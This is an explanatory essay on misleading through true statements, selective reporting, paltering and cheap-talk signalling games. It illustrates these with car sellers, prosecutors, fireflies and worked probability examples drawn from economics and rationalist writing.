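A seller who has persuaded himself of his own pitch never decides to mislead anyone. But if he always comes to believe whatever helps him sell, the result is much the same as if he had decided to mislead.

Davis's *Algorithmic Intent* (2020) proposes that we infer intent from what behaviour systematically achieves, whether or not the person is aware of it. Davis compares two kinds of mistake. Someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 has forgotten to carry the one. He gains nothing by the error and will correct it once somebody points it out. A father who means to talk calmly with his teenage son, but "loses control" and makes threats, is doing something different if he does so mainly when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants. We can predict his lapses from his goals, unlike the arithmetic error.

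If the seller is simply forgetful, he should misremember old gearboxes as new about as often as new ones as old. The chance that ten such mistakes would all favour him is about one in a thousand. But his mistakes could also favour him because the previous owners exaggerated and he believed them. The pattern is good evidence that something selected the claims for their effect on buyers, but this may have happened before the claims reached him.

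Davis would extend other words in the same way. He calls a signal "algorithmically" honest if it was selected for making receivers' beliefs more accurate, and deceptive if it was selected for making them less accurate. A Photuris firefly that imitates another species' mating signal to attract prey is deceptive in this sense, although it has no thoughts about lying. The indifferent seller fits neither definition, because what he says depends on what buyers will believe, not on whether the belief is accurate.

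One reader objected that this makes "intent" cover any adaptation. A man with pale skin would "intend" to get more vitamin D from the sun, even if he had never heard of vitamins. Another reader replied with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals only where doing so makes behaviour much easier to predict. Pale skin stays pale whatever happens, so attributing a goal doesn't help predict it, whereas the father changes his behaviour as his son resists. This answers the vitamin D example, but less clearly the firefly example, because evolution fixed the firefly's signal in much the same way as skin colour.

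Another worry is that people will use the idea to accuse each other of motives that nobody can disprove, and Davis thinks this may well happen. He says he cares only about which words describe the world most briefly. Critics answered that definitions have other purposes too, and that most talk of intent is about people. They have a point, since anyone deciding whether to punish the seller should ask whether he knew what he was doing. The buyer doesn't need to know this, because the seller can give her useless information without intending to.

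Whether the self-persuaded seller's speech is optimised to be believed depends on why he holds his belief. When he speaks, he says what he believes, so he isn't choosing his sentences by their effect on the buyer. But if he came to hold the belief because it helps him convince buyers, as Trivers's theory suggests, the optimisation happened earlier, when he formed the belief. By contrast, a man might believe that his car's brakes are fine because he can't bear the thought of the repair bill, and tell his wife so. He would believe it even if he had nobody to tell, so her reaction played no part in forming the belief. This is motivated reasoning, but he isn't choosing his words for what he gains if she believes them.

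### Losing track of one's own inventions

A seller who is indifferent to the truth can come to believe his own pitch by repeating it. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who hadn't been asked to praise it. For those who received $20, the difference was only 0.4. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. A person with only a dollar to justify his lie can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the task wasn't so bad.

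That explanation now looks doubtful, although the change in what people say they believe still seems real. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, tested nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. According to dissonance theory, they should have moved further if they felt free to refuse, but they didn't.

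A person can also say something false sincerely because they have forgotten, for the moment, what contradicts it. Davis describes a player who found a loophole in an online game and warned teammates not to mention it to the administrators. When the administrators later accused the player of cheating, the player protested with complete sincerity that nobody could have known it was forbidden, and only afterwards remembered the warning.

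A speaker who mixes truth with invention is especially likely to fall into this confusion. A liar who knows the gearbox is old has two separate things to remember, the fact and the story. The indifferent seller may have taken the date of the last service from the book, guessed the mileage and made up the new gearbox, all in one sentence. A month later he remembers the sentence, probably as something he knows about the car.

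Suppose a car salesman has told buyers that a hundred cars have new gearboxes. He had read about forty of them in the service books and made up the other sixty claims, half of which happened to be true. His daughter now wants to buy one of the hundred, and he wants to help her. If he had kept track of which claims he made up, he could tell her that he was certain about forty of the cars and had no idea about the rest. But he remembers all hundred claims in the same way, so he sincerely tells her that the gearbox is new, with only a 70% chance of being right. To do better, he would have to go back to the service books.

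## True statements selected to mislead

A seller who checks a car's service records and repeats only what he finds there can still mislead the buyer. He truthfully tells her that the car has a new gearbox and has had one owner, but doesn't mention that the clutch is about to fail, so she pays too much for it.

This seller follows the selection rule, but first he crosses out every sentence he believes is false. He then picks whichever of the rest will bring him the most. Unlike the indifferent seller, he has to know the facts. A long service history gives him more of them to choose from.

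### The wizard's oath

Some people adopt a rule against saying anything literally false as a code of honesty. In Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, a village headman trusts a wizard's story because wizards may keep the truth to themselves but never say what isn't so. Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* draws on this for a rule against saying literally false things that people will go on thinking the speaker believes, which leaves room for jokes. He thinks the rule makes him easier to believe when it matters, and that checking whether each sentence is literally true helps him notice his own half-truths. He hasn't urged it on anyone else, because it suits people who are quick with words. For example, someone who feels horrible and is asked "How are you?" has to think of a reply like "Getting along" before the silence becomes awkward.

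In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Davis replies that "Is this literally true?" can mean either "Is this true as my audience will understand it?", which is hard to establish, or "Is there some reading on which this is true?", which rules out very little. Davis suspects that people under pressure to mislead will settle for the second question, become skilled at misleading without lying, and congratulate themselves on their honesty. He offers this only as a hypothesis, but Yudkowsky's belief that the rule trains people to be honest with themselves is also untested.

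Davis's example is the State Science Institute's statement about the new alloy in *Atlas Shrugged*. Davis imagines an idealistic young scientist drafting it. The alloy has done better than steel in every test, but the scientist knows that his director wants something damaging and that his career depends on it. So he writes what the director wants and checks that each sentence is literally true. He writes, truthfully, that nobody can entirely discount an unknown molecular reaction. Every sentence passes his check, but the statement suggests the opposite of what the tests showed.

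Davis still sees some value in the oath. It matters most between enemies, since friends usually gain from telling each other the truth anyway. An enemy who can only pick out damaging truths can do less harm than one who can make things up. The Institute couldn't falsely announce that a bridge made of the alloy had collapsed. A reader who knew the Institute wanted to discredit the alloy could even have reasoned that its statement contained the worst it could find, so the metal must be very good. Davis doubts many readers would, because people trust an institution that calls itself scientific. The oath therefore protects listeners much better when they know what the speaker wants.

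Yudkowsky would lie to Nazis about Jews hidden in his attic, so he proposes a different rule, which he calls "meta-honesty". Under this rule, a person lies only where an unusually honest person would, and answers truthfully when asked what sort of situation would make him lie. Davis objects that a theory of when to tell outright lies does little about other ways to deceive. That is true of the proposal as it stands, but one could extend it to omissions. If a seller truthfully told a buyer what kinds of fault the seller would leave out, she would know how to interpret the seller's silence about the clutch.

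### Dropping reports and blurring them

Davis's *Algorithms of Deception!* (2019) shows how much a reporter can mislead a listener while reporting only things that happened. Davis wrote short computer programs in which a reporter observes a series of outcomes and sends reports to an audience, which uses them to estimate how common each outcome is. The four possible outcomes have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16.

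Suppose a garage examines 1,600 breakdowns for a taxi company, which will stock spare parts based on the garage's reports. The garage also sells gearboxes, which caused only 100 of the breakdowns. The garage could leave out 80% of the reports about other faults. Or it could pass on every report but group tyre and gearbox faults together as "power-to-road faults". The company doesn't know how these 900 faults divide, so it counts half of them as gearbox faults.

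| Cause | True number | After dropping 80% of the others | After merging tyres and gearboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 800 (50%) | 160 (40%) | 450 (28%) |
| Batteries | 400 (25%) | 80 (20%) | 400 (25%) |
| Brakes | 300 (19%) | 60 (15%) | 300 (19%) |
| Gearboxes | 100 (6%) | 100 (25%) | 450 (28%) |

Either way, the company buys at least four times as many gearboxes as it needs. In Davis's version, both reporters are sincere, and they are indignant when the listener accuses them of lying. One says that everything he reported really happened, and the other says that he reported everything he saw and can define a word however he likes.

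Merging categories differs from selective reporting in what the listener can recover after finding out, though one reader commented that it is another kind of selective reporting, since in both cases the listener gets only part of the evidence. If the company learns that the garage dropped four in five of the other reports at random, it can multiply the remaining counts by five to recover the true frequencies. If it learns what "power-to-road" means, it still can't divide the 900 faults into the original categories, so it has to ask for the original records. Another reader suggested asking reporters beforehand whether their reports would let the listener work out what she needs to know. A reporter who wrongly said yes would be either lying or too incompetent to rely on.

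### How to treat filtered evidence

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky returns to his clever arguer, who must now say only true things but can leave out some of what he knows. He advises the listener to consider both the stated fact and how likely a speaker with the arguer's habits would be to state it.

His example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. A head is twice as likely from the first kind, so each head doubles the odds in favour of that kind, and each tail halves them. If someone flips the coin five times and reports five heads, the odds are 2⁵, or 32 to 1. But if the listener knows that he flipped it ten times and reports only heads, she can work out that the other five were tails. The heads and tails cancel, so the odds are even.

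The way a speaker selects true statements can reverse what they are evidence for. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Davis considers a speaker who reports three heads from ten flips of a coin. If the speaker chose which three flips to report before seeing them, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin is biased towards heads. If he reports every head and no tails, the odds are 16 to 1 against it.

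Listeners rarely know the speaker's rule for certain, and even a slight suspicion of selective reporting should greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a stranger says he saw five heads. The listener thinks there is a 90% chance that he flipped the coin five times and a 10% chance that he flipped it ten times and left out the tails. Her odds that the coin is heads-prone should then be less than 8 to 1, instead of 32 to 1. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her odds should be about 2 to 1. A tails-prone coin gives five heads in five flips only once in 243 tries, but it gives exactly five heads in ten flips about 14% of the time. With such a coin, selective reporting is therefore by far the more likely explanation for the stranger's report.

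The same reasoning solves the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks door 1 of three, hoping to find money behind it, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. If he always opens an empty room she didn't choose, she should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the money, she should keep door 1.

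Yudkowsky also warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to assume a one-sided opponent is hiding more of them, so she has to face the facts he mentions. Courts hear two one-sided speakers because each has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, and less well when there are many.

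Selection can also happen without anyone planning to mislead. The James Lind Library's *2.7 Dealing with biased reporting of the available evidence* notes that researchers are less likely to report studies with disappointing results. Selection can start earlier, with who receives a treatment. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen give the example of a new treatment that the healthiest patients take. More of them do well than would in a random group, but their recovery is weaker evidence that the treatment works than the same recovery in a random group would be.

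Listeners can compare a speaker who leaves things out with other speakers, but this doesn't help if everyone leaves out the same things. Davis shows this with two political camps, the Blues and the Greens. Nine facts bear on a decision. Three seem to favour the Blues, three seem to favour the Greens, and three favour neither. In a Green town, anyone who mentions more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones gets into trouble. If the speakers are Green partisans, they mention no Blue facts, so people hear only six of the nine. If they are careful truth-seekers, each mentions one Blue fact, but they choose different ones, so people hear all nine, with each Blue fact mentioned a third as often as each of the others. By Davis's measure of how evenly a discussion covers the facts, this is about as good as hearing 8.2 of the nine equally often.

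Davis admits that he made up these assumptions, so the numbers only illustrate how such a filter could work. As a partial remedy, he suggests that speakers tell listeners what they are leaving out, if they can do so without being punished, since a listener who knows the rule can correct for it.

Davis returned to the problem in February 2026 with *Hazards of Selection Effects on Approved Information*. Approval can distort a record even when every check is honest. Suppose a dealer's mechanics inspect 200 cars, half of them faulty, and get one in ten of each kind wrong. They call 100 cars faulty, which is the right number. The manager doesn't like reports of faults, so he sends those cars back for a second inspection, which is always correct and clears the ten sound cars among them. This cuts the number of mistakes from 20 to ten, so the record is more accurate about individual cars. But it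 now lists 90 faulty cars instead of 100, and all the remaining mistakes favour the dealer.

### When silence gives the answer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller may gain nothing by withholding information. Suppose cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 are equally common. Each seller knows what his car is worth and can prove it with a free inspection report that he can't forge. If no seller shows a report, buyers will offer the average of $3,000. The sellers of the two best cars can get more by showing theirs. Buyers then realise that a car without a report is worth at most $3,000 and offer $2,000 for it, so the seller of the $3,000 car shows his report too. The offer falls to $1,500, and the seller of the $2,000 car does the same. Only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain from showing a report, so buyers can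 infer that a car without one is worth $1,000.

Economists call this unravelling. It is a problem for people who would rather refuse to answer than lie. Yudkowsky imagines that he has hidden a fugitive and a friend asks what he did last night. If he says "I can't confirm or deny" only when he has something to hide, his refusal reveals that he is hiding something. To prevent this, he would also have to say it after ordinary evenings, and there are so many things he might one day want to hide that he could never answer anything. Always refusing to answer works better for a single question, such as whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons.

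Unravelling also gives the wizard's oath a better defence than the one Davis offers. If a buyer knows that a seller never says anything false, she can rely on his statements as she would on an inspection report. If she asks whether the clutch is sound, he can't falsely say yes, as a seller willing to lie could, so if he starts talking about the paintwork she can guess that the clutch is faulty.

In practice, plenty of sellers keep quiet and get away with it, because the argument depends on several conditions:

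- **Buyers must know that the seller has the information.** Suppose half of all sellers, whatever their cars are worth, have no report. Buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding one, so the offer for a car without a report settles at about $2,570. Sellers who know that their cars are worth $1,000 or $2,000 can then hide among those who don't know.
- **Proof must be cheap.** If a report costs $600, the seller of the $2,000 car would be left with $1,400 after showing it. He can get $1,500 by staying silent.
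- **Buyers must be suspicious.** If they go on offering $3,000 for any car without a report, the sellers of the two worst cars will never show theirs.
- **The speaker must want the listener to think as well of the thing as possible.** A customer who could prove that she would pay up to $5,000 for a car would be foolish to show this to a dealer who sets the price.

Buyers also need to know what a seller could have shown them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a customer replacing an old furnace that isn't working well. The salesman shows her a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost, including fuel. If she knew he also had charts on repairs and noise, she could draw conclusions from his not showing them, but she may not know enough about furnaces to wonder whether he has them.

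A car seller who knows his customer can choose facts to suit her. This isn't always bad for her, because if she cares about boot space, she may be glad to hear about it. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that both sides can benefit when firms or political campaigns choose what to disclose to each person. The result depends on how much the senders compete, whether their audiences are wary of them, and whether firms can charge each customer a different price.

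### Choosing what to investigate

A speaker can steer a listener even if he hides nothing and the listener knows exactly what he is doing. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

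Suppose 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant has only a 30% chance of being guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, so he designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. If the investigation incriminated any more innocent people, the probability would fall below 50% and the judge would convict nobody.

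The judge has made no mistake in reasoning. He knows that half the people he convicts are innocent, but he can't tell which half. The investigation also hasn't made his verdicts more accurate. Without it, he would have acquitted everyone and been right about 70 defendants. With it, he is right about the 30 guilty people he convicts and the 40 innocent people he acquits, which is also 70.

The prosecutor's report depends on the facts, unlike the indifferent seller's claim. The prosecutor did his optimising earlier, when he chose which facts the report would depend on. A car seller does the same if he offers to pay for an inspection by a mechanic he knows is lenient.

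Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how the investigation works, but readers of a scientific study may not know why the researchers designed it as they did, so they can't allow for those reasons. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) discusses court documents about Meta's efforts to influence research on social media and young people's mental health. According to O'Connor, the documents include explicit plans to bias studies through their design. A reader of such a study could check that the results were accurate but would never see the designs the company had rejected.

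### Paltering

Misleading people with true statements is also called paltering. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) give examples from their own lives. One of them makes furniture, and when a friend admires a shop-bought desk in his office, he says "thank you". The other plays tournament bridge and can say he reached the finals of a world championship, without adding that a tenth of the pairs did.

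They suspect that paltering does more harm in total than lying. A palterer is harder to catch than a liar, can claim to have been misunderstood, and feels less uncomfortable. There may also be many ways to palter about something but only one or two ways to lie about it. They call this a conjecture and accept that instances of either would be hard to count.

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. They distinguish it from lying by omission, in which a person misleads by saying nothing. Their opening example is Bill Clinton, who told a television interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier.

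Paltering seems to be common. Time reported that in one study, more than half of the business executives surveyed at Harvard Business School admitted to paltering. Rogers and colleagues found that many negotiators would rather palter than lie. Those who paltered did about as well as those who lied. They tended to get more out of a deal than those who told the truth, but were also more likely to end up with no deal.

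People who paltered, or misled others with true statements, thought it was more ethical than lying because they had said nothing false. But people who found out they had been misled judged paltering about as harshly as lying. They thought it was especially unethical if the palterer had been answering a direct question.

People also disagree about leaving things out for kind reasons. Yudkowsky quotes the summary of a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought it was more ethical to withhold information than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers focused on how guilty they would feel, and listeners on whether the deception would help or harm them. This is another reason not to rely on the wizard's oath to judge what other people will forgive.

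The researchers behind the blog Data Colada have since reported evidence of fraud in four studies from other papers by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paltering paper. They said they believed that many more of her papers contained fake data. On the website Many Co-Authors, three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper say she was involved in collecting data only for the second pilot study, and the fourth says he doesn't know. If the three are right, the doubts about her data don't extend to the six main experiments.

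Asking direct questions helps. Rogers and colleagues describe an experiment by Schweitzer and Croson (1999) in which participants negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault to buyers who didn't ask direct questions. They were far more likely to disclose it when asked, although some lied.

Schauer and Zeckhauser say that the law is becoming less tolerant of paltering. Perjury and the traditional law of fraud don't cover it, but American securities law punishes firms for leaving out important facts, and people can now sue over half-truths and evasions. Such cases are harder to prove than lies, because a court has to decide what the listener would have taken the speaker to mean, as well as whether each sentence was true.

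## What a listener can infer from an interested speaker

A car buyer has to decide while the car is still for sale, and she rarely knows what kind of seller she has met. Suppose 70% of sellers are careful. They say the gearbox is new 95% of the time when it is new and 5% of the time when it is old. The other 30% are indifferent to the truth and say the gearbox is new in every car they sell. The buyer can't tell them apart by their manner, and before the seller speaks she thinks there is a 50% chance that the gearbox is new.

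If the gearbox is new, the chance that she hears the claim is 0.7 × 95% + 30% = 96.5%. If it is old, the chance is 0.7 × 5% + 30% = 33.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.9, so hearing the claim raises her confidence only to 74%, compared with 95% if every seller were careful.

Indifferent sellers lower the price that careful sellers can charge. Suppose the buyer will pay $500 more for a gearbox that is certainly new than for one that is certainly old, and adjusts her offer to her confidence. A careful seller whose habits she knew could charge $475 extra. In the mixed market he can charge only $371 extra, and so can a seller who never looked. Keeping better records wouldn't help the careful sellers much. Even if they never made a mistake, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and her confidence could not exceed 77%. The first few indifferent sellers lower the ratio the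 most. If they made up only 5% of the market, it would fall from 19 to just under 10.

Silence is still just as informative, because only careful sellers are ever silent. If a seller says nothing about the gearbox, the buyer's confidence in it still drops to 5%.

She can also learn about the seller from the claim. Out of 100 sellers, 35 careful ones and all 30 indifferent ones will make it, so she should lower the probability that this seller is careful from 70% to 54%. A more surprising claim should lower it further. If only one gearbox in ten were new, she should be 24% confident that this one was new after hearing the claim, and she should think the seller three times as likely to be indifferent as careful.

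### Cheap talk

So far the share of careful sellers has been fixed, but whether a seller tells the truth may depend on what he gains by it. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't check. A poker bet isn't cheap talk, because a bluffer loses money when somebody calls. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) think economists are wrong to assume, as they sometimes do, either that talking leads people to the best outcome for everyone or that nobody should believe talk at all.

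The pessimistic view does describe one possible outcome of every such game. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that there is always a "babbling equilibrium". An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In this one, the speaker's words have no connection with the facts and the listener ignores them. Neither has a reason to change, because he can't influence a listener who ignores him and she can't learn from words unconnected with the facts. Babbling is the only equilibrium if one side's gain is always the other's loss, or if the listener has two options and the speaker always wants her to take the same one. An example of the second case is a seller who wants the buyer to take the car whatever the state of its gearbox.

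*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cases where the speaker's and listener's interests partly match. Suppose a car needs between $0 and $1,000 of work, with every amount equally likely, and only the mechanic knows how much. The owner wants to spend exactly that amount, while the mechanic wants her to spend $100 more. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between what she spends and what that person wants her to spend. If she believed his figures, he would add $100 to each one. She would learn to subtract $100, and he would then add $200, and so on, so he cannot credibly report an exact figure.

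A rough description can be believed. Say the mechanic calls the job "minor" below $300 and "major" above it. The owner spends $150 on a minor job and $650 on a major one, the middle of each range. When the car needs exactly $300, the mechanic would like her to spend $400, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. When it needs less, he prefers "minor", because $650 is further than $150 from what he wants her to spend. He therefore tells the truth about which range the figure is in.

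Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, all equilibrium talk has this form: the speaker reveals only which range the truth lies in. The ranges become finer as the two sides' interests come closer together. For the mechanic, an equation in Wolitzky's lecture gives these results:

| Extra spending the mechanic wants | Most detailed advice he can credibly give |
|---|---|
| $20 | Five ranges, divided at $40, $160, $360 and $640 |
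| $50 | Three ranges, divided at $133 and $467 |
| $100 | Two ranges, divided at $300 |
| $250 or more | None |

The ranges widen towards the top because he is tempted to exaggerate. At $250 he can't tell her anything, even though they would both want to spend more on a $900 fault than on a $50 one.

The mechanic's bias doesn't earn him anything on average, since the owner allows for it. Wolitzky shows that, with preferences like these, both sides do better the more the speaker reveals. If the mechanic wants an extra $100, the owner typically misses the right amount by $176 when the mechanic uses the two words and by $289 when he babbles. The mechanic would gain if he could prove to her that he had no stake in the repair.

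Facts are harder to exaggerate slightly when their possible values are far apart. If every repair costs $0, $250, $500 or $750, a mechanic who wants $100 extra does better to state the true cost. The truth leaves him $100 short of what he wants, while overstating by one step would put him $150 over.

Asking a second mechanic can also help. Wolitzky describes an arrangement where the listener consults two experts and, if they disagree, does something that both would hate, such as scrapping the car. If each expects the other to be truthful, neither gains by lying. He notes that there may not be any single action that both experts hate. The arrangement would also fail if the two mechanics could agree on a story beforehand.

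### A speaker who always wants the same belief

The mechanic wants the owner to spend more on a bad fault than on a small one, so what he wants depends on the facts, while the indifferent seller wants the same thing whatever the facts are. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses speakers like the seller, whose gain depends only on what the listener does. Its examples include salespeople on commission, politicians who want to be elected and lawyers who want a favourable ruling.

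Every message such a speaker uses in equilibrium must be worth the same to him. If one were worth more, he would use it every time, and it would stop carrying information. A seller with one car and one question to answer about it therefore has nothing useful to say. "The gearbox is new" will always sell the car better than "The gearbox is old", so he says it whether or not it is true.

A seller with two cars may be able to help a buyer choose between them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, whose *Clearly Biased Experts* (2008) set out the general idea, give the example of a seller who earns the same commission on either of two products. Suppose each car is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to the buyer, and so is her best alternative, whose value only she knows. Without advice, she expects either car to be worth $5,000 and buys half the time. The better car is worth $6,667 on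 average, so if the seller names it and she believes him, she buys two thirds of the time. Both gain, and he has no reason to name the worse car.

He has no reason to name the better one either. Since she can't check, naming a car at random would bring him just as many sales, so he wouldn't spend five minutes finding out which was better. The slightest dislike of lying is enough to make him truthful, but only if he already knows which car is better. The seller with scruples in the gearbox example, by contrast, needed to value honesty at more than $220.

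Lipnowski and Ravid show that a speaker can sometimes inform a listener even when he prefers one of the listener's choices. Suppose a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 points if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. He will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is the good one, and at exactly 75% he is indifferent between passing it and passing neither. If he trusted the think tank's advice, it would recommend the second reform every time.

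The think tank can gain the lawmaker's trust by making its favourite recommendation less reliable. Suppose it faces this choice 120 times, and each reform is the good one 60 times. It recommends the second reform in all 60 cases where the second is good and in 20 where the first is good. That recommendation is right in 60 of 80 cases, exactly 75%, and the lawmaker follows it half the time. It recommends the first reform in the remaining 40 cases, when the first is certainly good, and he always follows. Either recommendation earns the think tank 1 point on average, so it gains nothing by switching. Without advice, he would pass neither reform and the think tank would get 0.

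The think tank would do better still if it could commit to this pattern in advance, like the prosecutor who must report the results of his investigation. The lawmaker could then follow every recommendation, and the average would rise to 5/3. Without that commitment, the lawmaker has to ignore half the recommendations of the second reform to keep the think tank honest about the first.

Such arrangements may be fragile. The think tank has to mix its recommendations in proportions that depend on facts it doesn't care about. Wolitzky suspects that if the speaker had some small private reason to prefer one message on a given day, he would send that message. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that a speaker's best equilibrium is robust only if it reveals nothing or sometimes reveals one state of affairs with certainty. The think tank's scheme meets this condition, since a recommendation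 of the first reform is always right. Even so, a real lobbyist seems unlikely to keep to the proportions.

### Whether a discounted lie still deceives

In the mixed market, the buyer knows that 30% of sellers will say anything, and her 74% is correct on average, so it might seem that nobody has deceived her. Davis examines this puzzle in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* with an invented species of firefly. For these fireflies, a new patch of forest has a 1/3 chance of containing a mate, a 1/6 chance of containing a predator and a 1/2 chance of containing neither. At first only mates flash a signal, so a firefly that sees the signal can be certain of a mate.

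Then some predators begin to copy the signal. A firefly that still trusts it lowers its estimate of the chance of meeting a predator from 1/6 to 0 just as it approaches one. This fits Davis's first attempt at a definition, on which a signal is deceptive if it lowers the probability the receiver gives to the truth and benefits the sender.

Over many generations, the fireflies adapt to respond to the signal as if they knew that predators use it too. The probabilities after a flash are now 2/3 for a mate, 1/3 for a predator and 0 for neither. When a predator flashes, the estimated chance of a predator doubles, from 1/6 to 1/3. By the definition, the predator's signal is no longer deceptive, because the fireflies' response now accounts for predators using it. Davis compares this to an executive in the book *Moral Mazes* who wondered whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

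The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this conclusion. They agree that the predator's signal seems deceptive but contend that it isn't, since not all sneaky behaviour is deception. Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett avoid the conclusion by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. They say a signal gets its meaning from cases where sender and receiver want the same thing, so the flash means "mate" even though it carries the information "mate or predator, two to one". Davis is not much concerned with which English word people use. He wants a way to say that something has optimised the predator's flash to make others' picture of the world less accurate, and he adds that deception needs a working signal to exploit.

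Readers of Davis's essay attacked the definition. One imagined a population of 100 people in which 98 tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and the other two are evil and lie. Of the 51 people who would say they are good, 49 would be telling the truth, so a listener who hears a stranger say it should be 96% sure that he is good. If he is lying, he has succeeded completely, even though she knows exactly how common liars are. But the probability she assigns to his being an evil liar has also risen, from 2% to 4%, so by the definition he hasn't deceived her. Another reader objected that evil people who thought strategically would all lie. "I'm good" would then give the listener no information, but some people may do terrible things and still dislike lying.

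A second example shows where the definition goes wrong. A woman is looking for something that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of her. Two thirds of witnesses want to help her, and the rest want to send her the opposite way. It is to the north, but a hostile witness says "south". Her confidence in south rises from 1/4 to 2/3. Her confidence in north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because she allows for hostile witnesses, but she still walks south. A better definition would cover all her beliefs that affect what she does, not only the probability she gives to the truth.

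The same correction applies to the buyer. When an indifferent seller with an old gearbox makes the claim, her confidence rises from 50% to 74%, further from the truth, even though she has allowed for sellers like him. He profits because most other sellers are careful. For the adapted fireflies, the flash only saves trips to empty patches. It doesn't help them tell mates from predators, since mates were already twice as common. If predators became so common that approaching a flash was no longer worth the risk, fireflies would stop responding, and predators would gain nothing by flashing.

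### Weak arguments that backfire

A listener who knows what a speaker wants can also learn from how strong the speaker's argument is. Suppose a prosecutor calls only one witness, whose circumstantial evidence points slightly towards guilt. Jurors may become less inclined to convict after hearing it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) attributes this to the jurors' expectation that the prosecutor would have used stronger evidence if he had any.

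The Stick Contest is a game that tests what a listener can infer from interested speakers. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who must decide whether their average length is more than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One earns a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if she says "shorter", and the judge knows which contestant wants which answer. Each contestant shows her one stick. They can't lie, but they can filter the evidence by choosing which stick to show.

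Suppose every whole-inch length is equally likely and the "longer" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random, the chance that the average of his five sticks is above 5 inches is about 54%. But if he always shows his longest stick, the other four are at most 6 inches long, and the chance is under 3%.

Real listeners are likely to expect something in between. In the model of Barnett and colleagues, the chance that a contestant shows a particular stick is proportional to

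(belief in his claim if the judge took the stick at face value)^β

where β measures how strongly she thinks he is trying to persuade her. At β = 0 he picks at random, and as β grows he becomes certain to show the strongest stick he has. The researchers' best estimate from participants' answers was 2.26. At that value, a contestant holding both a 9-inch and a 6-inch stick would be about twice as likely to show the longer one. The judge then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stick she sees to the sticks he probably had.

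The experiment's 723 participants first looked at sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. Then they acted as judge, saw a single stick and marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. Of the participants, 485 (67%) had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw the weakest supporting evidence, a stick one inch from the midpoint, their average belief in the contestant's claim fell to 34.7. The other 238 had expected weaker evidence, and their average stayed at 50.1.

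The theory predicts that difference, which is hard to explain if people simply dislike weak arguments. But participants were not randomly assigned their expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were thinking. Everyone also played the contestant's part first, which may have prompted some to think about tactics. The model fitted the answers better than older models in which people compare evidence with a fixed standard, though its advantage was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

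The effect depends on the speaker being unable to invent evidence. If the best thing an honest but selective seller can say about a car is that the ashtray is clean, the buyer should worry. A seller indifferent to the truth could have claimed it had a new gearbox whatever its condition, so if he mentions the ashtray, she learns only what he thinks will persuade her. Barnett and colleagues add that a speaker whose motives are unclear may avoid his strongest argument to look neutral. His listener would then have reason to be suspicious of strong evidence too.

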